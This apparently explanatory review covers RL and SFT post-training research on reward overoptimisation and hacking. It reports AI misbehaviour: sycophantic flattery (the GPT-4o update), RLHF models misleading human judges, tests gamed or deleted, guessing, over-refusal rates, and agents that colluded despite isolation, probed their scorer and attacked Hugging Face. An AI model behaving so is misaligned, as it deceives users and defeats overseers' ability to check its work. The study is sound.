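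Guessing explains little of this result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. For 24 of the 25 that the base model solved, at least one of its solutions had valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, similar to that of its own most typical solutions.

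The choice of algorithm made little difference. Across PPO, GRPO and four others, the trained model's pass@1 was always about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k* tested, even when both had many attempts. This is evidence that distillation does more than bring out methods the student model already has. In this comparison, SFT on a stronger teacher's solutions extended what the model could do, while reinforcement learning on its own solutions did not.

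*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) challenged the idea that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. The trained model beat its starting point over a wide range of *k*, including on some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made. Gains were largest where the starting model was weak. The result counts against a general rule that reinforcement learning can't add abilities, but it doesn't contradict the measurements of Yue and colleagues, who had left open whether longer training could overtake the base model.

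### How pretraining coverage decides the matter

One difficulty with both studies is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the base models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems that take two to ten operations. They then ran GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

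On problems of the lengths covered in pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems were used for training. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 per cent. The base model could already solve some of these in 128 attempts. The training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, on which the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that pretraining already covered, or that were far too hard, did not bring the same gains.

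A second experiment tested whether skills carried over to problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. With GRPO, they did not carry over when the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. At 1 per cent, they carried over even to problems with 20 operations, although pretraining had included only two-operation problems in that setting.

The experiments used tiny models on one kind of problem, and the exact thresholds won't carry over to larger models. Still, they offer a good explanation for the conflicting results. School mathematics is very common in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning has little left to add at a high *k*. Logic puzzles like those in *ProRL* are rarer, which leaves more for it to add.

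The newest evidence suggests that the gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2, which are publicly released copies saved during pretraining and midtraining. Two checkpoints scored 3.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic before this training. After the same training with a reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent. A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will gain.

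The distinction between reliability and ability also blurs in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 5 per cent of the time, it completes the task about once in ten trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time. The base model could already get each step right occasionally, but it had practically no chance of completing the whole task. Something like this may have happened in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's longer problems. Reliability matters for short tasks too, because 64 attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one is right.

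### Why can random rewards help?

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing behaviour, it might sometimes do so even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. They trained the model using GRPO with several different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, it scored 49.4 per cent.

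| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Coin toss | +21.4 |
| Answer in a box | +13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from a correct reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a coin toss penalises right answers as often as it reinforces them. Even if most of the rewarded answers were right, that would not explain the gain.

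The researchers found that training had changed how the model solved problems. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 96 per cent. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Random rewards generally didn't help Llama and OLMo models either.

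Shao, Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clip favours behaviour that is already common. With ε at 0.2, the clip never limits upward updates to a token with a probability of 0.9, but downward updates have no effect once the probability has fallen below 0.72. Random upward and downward updates therefore no longer cancel out, and the likely token becomes even more likely. When the researchers removed the effect of the clip in three ways, random rewards brought no reliable improvement over 650 steps. Individual runs were unstable, and some improved or got worse by chance.

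This may explain why a random reward lowered accuracy from 67.3 to 47.7 per cent in Chaudhry's experiment. Chaudhry updated the policy only once on each batch, so the clip never took effect. Random updates would then push the policy in no consistent direction, which can easily make a model that already does well worse. Neither paper tests this explanation, and Chaudhry's result comes from a single run. Chaudhry also used a different model and task, and that model may have had no underused habit, like writing Python, for training to strengthen.

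Contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the MATH-500 experiment and also found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that, given the first 60 per cent of a problem's text, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The results of Shao, Li and colleagues on AIME 2025, which is newer than their models, fit this account. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

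*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links certain layers of the network to a switch from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it correctly only after training, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain.

Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Alibaba's official chat template made the Qwen base models much less accurate, so training could raise the score just by getting the model used to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model improved by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. An improvement in sampled accuracy can also come largely from formatting. When Chaudhry rewarded the model only for stating a final answer, its sampled accuracy rose from 42.5 to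 60.3 per cent, but its greedy accuracy fell slightly.

None of these explanations accounts for every result. Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems in their OLMo experiments, so leaked questions can't explain the gains. They also trained two checkpoints on the same stored completions with the same random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which checkpoint had written the completions. The one from early midtraining gained 4.5 or 13.7. Since the training data were identical, the difference must come from the models. In the best of 16 runs, the midtraining checkpoint rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but picking out that run requires knowing the right answers, so the average is a better measure of what random rewards do.

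Researchers have not settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse, so Chaudhry's run is not an isolated case. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao, Li and colleagues give the clip as the explanation and say that gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability. A claim that a new reward improves reasoning therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards and tests on more than one model family.

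### What happens when the rules change?

The comparisons so far tested models mostly on problems like those they had trained on. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules between training and testing. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a queen, a 2 and two aces, a correct answer is (10 + 2) × (1 + 1) under the training rule and 12 × 2 × 1 × 1 under the test rule. The prompt always stated the current rule.

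The other task was to find a route through a city. In training, the model gave absolute directions such as "north", and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "left". Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with some SFT, then with either more SFT or PPO. The table shows success under the new rules. For navigation, this is the share of individual steps that were right.

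| Task | Before (%) | After more SFT (%) | After PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

PPO improved every result, while more SFT made every one worse. The score probably fell from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent because the model was still writing "north" and "east", not because it had forgotten how to find its way. Picking one of the permitted relative directions at random would have scored much higher. All its demonstrations had used "north" and "east"-style directions, and nothing in the loss encouraged it to use the rule in the prompt. PPO gained only about three points in the card game, so the contrast comes more from the damage done by SFT than from strong generalisation by PPO. Chu and colleagues also found the initial SFT necessary, because it stabilised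 the output format enough for reinforcement learning to work.

The title is too broad. SFT alone, on dozens of varied tasks, improved FLAN on kinds of task it had not been trained on. Chaudhry's RFT models scored between 25.5 and 28.5 per cent on unfamiliar problems with more steps and wider number ranges, compared with 25.0 for the base model. RFT trains on the model's own varied solutions, whereas the demonstrations in the card and navigation tasks all followed one rule. GRPO scored higher still, at 30.8 to 33.8 per cent, even though between a fifth and a half of its answers hit the length limit and counted as wrong.

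Another challenge is that reinforcement learning may generalise better because of the problems it learns from. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning implicitly favours problems of medium difficulty, which a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. According to Chaudhry's summary, SFT on a training set filtered by difficulty could beat GRPO on unfamiliar data. Chaudhry's curated set tested the same idea, but the filter did not help. However, the earlier study fine-tuned on reference answers to image tasks, and its best filter kept easy examples as well as medium ones. Selecting problems may be enough only when good answers are already available and the model does not have to find them itself.

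### Which method forgets less?

Training on a new task can also damage a model's existing abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that performed similarly on a new task after SFT or reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning preserved much more of their earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the trained model had moved from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence on prompts from the new task.

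The train question shows how two equally accurate models can differ in their distance from the original model. Suppose the original model answers "2 h 45 min" with probability 0.4 and "165 minutes" with probability 0.1, and is otherwise wrong. If training doubles the probability of both right answers, the model is always right and its KL divergence from the original is ln 2, or 0.69. If it learns instead from demonstrations that all use "165 minutes", and always gives that answer, it is also always right, but the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it works with answers the model already gives, whereas SFT moves the model towards its demonstrations, however unusual they are for that model.

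On this account, the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. In a small experiment in *RL's Razor*, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. RFT should also cause little forgetting, since it trains on the model's own correct answers. Chaudhry's GSM8K results are consistent with this, because both RFT and GRPO improved the score. But they are a weak test of forgetting, since GSM8K's word problems are close to the training task and a reward for merely stating an answer improved the score just as much.

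Reinforcement learning can also do damage, as the alignment tax in InstructGPT shows. InstructGPT's PPO training optimised a learned reward over a broad range of requests, and the policy may have moved far from the SFT model. The advantage described in *RL's Razor* comes from staying close to the starting point, but a long run or a strong reward can take a policy far from it.

### Fewer kinds of answer

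The concern that reinforcement learning narrows a model's output predates reasoning models. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to new kinds of input, especially those furthest from the training data. But repeated answers to the same prompt were much more alike from the RLHF model than from the SFT model.

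Optimising the KL-penalised objective will probably make a model's answers somewhat less varied. If two good answers differ slightly in reward and β is small, the best policy gives almost all the probability to the higher-scoring one. With a verifiable reward, all correct answers score the same, so the objective does not favour any of them. Sampling still can, because a more common correct answer appears in more groups and so receives more updates, which make it more common still.

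Pass@k indirectly tests whether useful variety survives, and Yue and colleagues used it to look for causes of lost variety. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. They then sampled from a trained model at a higher temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model was still ahead at large *k*, so the trained model had lost some solutions as well as becoming more repetitive. Sampling 32 completions per prompt during training instead of eight also helped slightly. A small KL penalty, which is supposed to preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

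Training on correct answers may cause much of this loss, even without reinforcement learning. All of Chaudhry's RFT models solved fewer problems in 64 attempts than the base model, though the differences are small for a test of 100 problems. Chaudhry also cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who tested the two halves of the reinforcement learning signal separately. Reinforcing only correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger *k*, while penalising only wrong answers often matched GRPO. In the train example, raising the probability of "2 h 45 min" takes some away from "165 minutes", which is also right. Lowering the probability of "2 h 85 min" leaves more for both correct answers.

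## What happens when the reward is wrong?

Every reward is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer is useful or a program works. Training on the reward helps only as long as the two agree, and strong optimisation pressure tends to push a policy towards completions where they differ. In post-training this is called reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reward hacking affects both learned and computed rewards, though the remedies differ.

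### A rising score and falling quality

Developers can see the reward model's score at every step of training, but they seldom know what people would think of the same completions, because asking them costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of completions. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO and tracked the gold score, which was not used to train the policy.

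The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. It is back at its starting value where log *d* = *a*/*b*, at a *d* about 2.7 times as large. The table uses invented values, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5.

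| KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Best-of-*n* sampling gave a similar curve, with *d* in place of log *d*. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it held in new tests with *n* up to 60,000.

Part of the gap between the two scores is noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error, selecting high scores also favours positive errors. When the errors vary as much as the true quality, only half of each apparent gain is real. Such noise makes progress look larger than it is, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to completions unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, rewarding length can be right for that data but wrong for much longer answers. In other experiments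 with InstructGPT's set-up, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same equation fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments used as the gold score. The researchers also corrected the training objective for length, but quality still fell when the policy moved too far, and the correction may have made this worse.

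### Penalties, early stopping and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty is the usual protection against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect as stopping the run early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. Still, the penalty evidently limits the harm a bad reward can do but does not make the reward more accurate.

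Early stopping is simpler. DeepSeek used a form of it when it limited R1's training on preference rewards to 400 steps to avoid reward hacking. But it is hard to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see when the gold score peaked, but a developer has to get new judgements from people or from a grader not used in training. OpenAI did something similar when it used human ratings to choose InstructGPT's KL coefficient.

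A better reward model raises the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the peak was higher with larger proxies and with more comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance at any size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same distance. The original law does not include the number of comparisons, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should move for a given number.

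Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest completions and retrain the reward model. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k* and each follows the same curve, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

With the invented values above and *d* = 5, four rounds give 4.4 instead of 1.0. This calculation probably overstates the gain, because it assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. There is still good reason to expect a gain, because fresh comparisons cover the kind of text the policy has started to write, where the old reward model was unreliable. They don't reduce noise, which the formula includes in *a*.

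### Agreement as a shortcut

The gold model was correct by definition, but people who compare answers can make errors that a larger reward model will only reproduce more faithfully. For example, they may prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is researchers' term for a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. If someone says, "I think the train takes 2 h 85 min", a sycophantic reply would confirm it.

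Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and some switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When the user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, the assistants analysed it as her poem, although they could name the right author when asked.

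To test whether human feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then used a logistic regression to predict the human choices from these features. The regression was right on 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

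A slight preference in the data could become a strong tendency in the policy. If an answer wins 56 per cent of the time instead of 50, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward 0.24 higher than its rival's. At InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, the optimal policy would multiply that answer's odds by *e*¹², or about 160,000. This calculation assumes the answers are otherwise equal, and real training stops far short of the optimum.

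Later work suggests the preference is even weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. A user who correctly works out that the journey takes 2 h 45 min should be told so. Preference data therefore favours agreement to some extent, in some subjects and under some labelling procedures, but a reward that penalised all agreement would also be wrong, because it would penalise agreeing with users who are right.

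Optimising against a real reward model also had mixed effects. As Sharma and colleagues optimised harder against the one Anthropic had trained for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also tried a simple fix, adding a user's request for truthful answers to the dialogue before the reward model scored each answer. Picking the best of several answers by these scores gave more truthful results than picking by the ordinary scores. The reward model could evidently distinguish true answers from agreeable ones, but it gave truth too little weight unless the user had asked for it.

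### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of the problem within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

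A made-up example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose a user insists on "2 h 85 min". The primary reward gives a polite correction 1 point and agreement 0.4, while the rating-based reward gives the correction 0.2 and agreement 1.

| Weight of the ratings | Correction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Neither reward has changed, but the policy now gets a higher reward by agreeing. This switch happens when the ratings have a weight of about 43 per cent, and it can't be detected from the average reward.

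OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. That response was poor evidence about sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a policy that has learned to earn approval will score well on a test of approval.

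OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and then restored the earlier model. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat it as a reason to block a release even when the trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These measures are sensible, but most of them detect a bad policy after training and don't change the reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the new reward, which would show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

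### Answers that convince without being right

People can reject a wrong answer if they recognise it as wrong, which limits the damage. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognise. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, once against a reward model based on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena and once against one built for the task. In another task, a model of similar size wrote programs. People with relevant experience then judged the models' answers to 250 problems per task, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

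| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' errors before (%) | Judges' errors after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. With the task-specific reward, judges accepted 65.1 per cent of the wrong answers after training, up from 41.0 per cent, and their judgements overall were less accurate than random guessing. Wen and colleagues concluded from the judges' comments that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments.

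These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code which, they say, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but it is uncertain whether a normal RLHF run on models like these produces a measurable effect. The short time limits also affected the figures, because a judge with an hour and the full passage would have caught more of the errors.

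Developers who use human approval as the reward can't also rely on it as their only check on the result. Wen and colleagues could compare approval with correctness because people working more slowly and carefully had already established the right answers to the questions, and the programs had extensive tests.

### Programs that pass the tests

Replacing human judgement with tests removes flattery from the reward, but the tests still have gaps. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they studied how their judges worked and found that each wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63),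 while true correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated hurried checking well but was a poor measure of whether the program worked. After training, the model wrote partly wrong programs that passed all the judges' tests, and its code was less readable. The bugs may have changed the size of the effect, but this reward still gives full reward to a program that fails the other 32 tests.

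Suppose the task is to write a program that calculates journey times, and the tests are 14:20 to 17:05 and 09:00 to 10:30. A program that subtracts times correctly but fails for overnight trains passes both tests. So does one that only stores the two answers. GRPO would give both programs the same advantage as a correct one.

Better tests are the most direct remedy, because they remove the mismatch between the reward and the goal instead of limiting how far the policy can exploit it. A test at a randomly chosen time catches the stored answers, and a test that crosses midnight catches the other fault. DeepSeek checked its generated tests against contestants' wrong submissions to see whether they caught the errors. But somebody has to think of a fault, or have an example of it, before a test can catch it. Agents that can edit files can also change the tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are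 Not the Target of AI Agents* mentions agents that deleted failing test cases. Developers can prevent this by running the tests from a copy the agent can't reach.

Telling the model not to cheat would be easier, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, found in 2025 that such instructions made a negligible difference, according to the same article. This evidence is second-hand, but one would expect the result if training had already rewarded the hack, because a test-based reward doesn't depend on whether the model obeyed the instruction.

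Another idea is to change the instruction during training so that it permits the shortcut. If the model is told that only passing the tests matters, it follows the instruction when it writes a program with stored answers, and the update no longer reinforces ignoring the user's wishes. That might keep the habit from carrying over to requests without such permission. But it doesn't make the program better, and it depends on the model behaving differently once the permission is gone, so it can at best supplement better tests.

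If a bug makes a problem unsolvable, every honest attempt earns a reward of 0, and any attempt that earns 1 must have exploited a fault. Hacking is then the only behaviour that training reinforces on that problem. GRPO gives these hacks extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single hack gets an advantage of +2.65 in a group of eight and +7.9 in a group of 64. Requiring a human solution, or at least one verified solution, for each problem would let developers remove the unsolvable ones.

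### When guessing pays

A reward can be wrong even when the answer key is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper traces such answers to both pretraining and post-training. Some facts in the pretraining data, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that.

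Suppose the policy has a 20 per cent chance of being right.

| Scoring | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Expected score of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Penalty of 1 for errors | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |

Under the first rule a guess is always worth at least as much as an admission of ignorance, however unlikely it is to be right. Under the second, the expected score of a guess is 0.2 − 0.8, so the policy does better by abstaining. In general, with a penalty *c* and a probability *p* of being right, guessing pays only if

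$$p-c\,(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues propose including the required level of confidence in each test question, so that a model can apply the right threshold.

Their argument is mainly about benchmarks. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and developers compete on those scores. Their claim about post-training rests on this incentive, not on a training experiment. But the reward in RLVR usually has the same form, and GRPO turns it directly into an update. Suppose a group of eight completions contains four admissions of ignorance, one lucky guess and three wrong guesses. With right-or-wrong scoring, the lucky guess has an advantage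 of +2.65 and the other seven completions have −0.38 each. The guesses gain 1.51 in total and the admissions lose 1.51. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, each admission has an advantage of +0.38, the lucky guess +1.89 and each wrong guess −1.13, so the totals are reversed.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related change, rewarding the model for answering "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.3, guessing earns more on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a 30 per cent chance of being right. Across several models and datasets, moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. First training the model on examples of abstaining could also help, if done carefully.

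The reward for abstaining should be moderate because, early in training, a policy may solve a hard problem in only 5 per cent of attempts. If the reward for abstaining is higher than the average reward for an attempt, the policy may stop attempting the problem, leaving no correct solutions to reinforce. A penalty for errors carries the same risk. Both methods also depend on the model's internal state containing some signal of which answers are likely to be right, because no scoring rule can supply that signal if it is missing.

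### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof of a break-in. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness couldn't be used for a break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another then found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

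Within hours, the agents could calculate the flag for any task. As far as METR could tell, that would have been enough for a passing score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, the agents believed that it did. They spent days looking for a general way around the supposed check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. An early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the aim as stealing solutions, but many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution to steal. METR read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

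One would expect this behaviour from models that had learned in training to treat the score as the goal, and the impossible tasks left them no honest way to earn it. But METR's investigation doesn't establish that training was the cause. It covered an evaluation, and the scope agreed with OpenAI didn't include how the behaviour arose in training. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

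Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, to give the others information about the scorer. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that each agent was optimising only for its own score. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope, and that they joined because they thought the shared research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Reinforcement learning could have produced that inclination, but so could other parts of training, or the messages.

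Before this incident, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some of the agents escaped a test environment or invented results. These cases are much more serious than a program with stored answers. Investigators would need to compare models from before and after particular training runs to find out whether this behaviour grew from smaller hacks that training had rewarded. METR has asked for such access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

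METR could examine the agents' motives only because they had written their reasoning down, often in blunt terms. It notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning. The argument for avoiding it is that if a grader scored the reasoning, a model could increase its reward by making the reasoning look acceptable without changing its behavior. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1, by contrast, covered the reasoning as well as the answer. The drawback of leaving the reasoning out of the reward is that a hack the model openly describes still gets full reward if the tests miss it. Developers can reduce this problem by reading a sample of the reasoning to find faults in the tests and then fixing them, which changes the reward but still bases it only on the result.

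## How is safe behaviour trained, and does it last?

Developers use the same methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly as they use for any other behaviour. The hard part of training refusals is getting the model to refuse only harmful requests. A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, but it also won't explain how to kill (stop) a Python process. Researchers therefore need both the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

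### Demonstrations of refusal

The simplest method is SFT on safe answers to harmful prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared plain SFT with SFT on demonstrations that include reasoning about the request before the answer. The table shows attack success on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, and over-refusal on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Attack success, plain SFT (%) | Attack success, with reasoning (%) | Over-refusal, plain SFT (%) | Over-refusal, with reasoning (%) |
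|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 6.7 | 59.6 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0 | 7.9 | 36.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4 | 4.3 | 62.4 | 24.0 |

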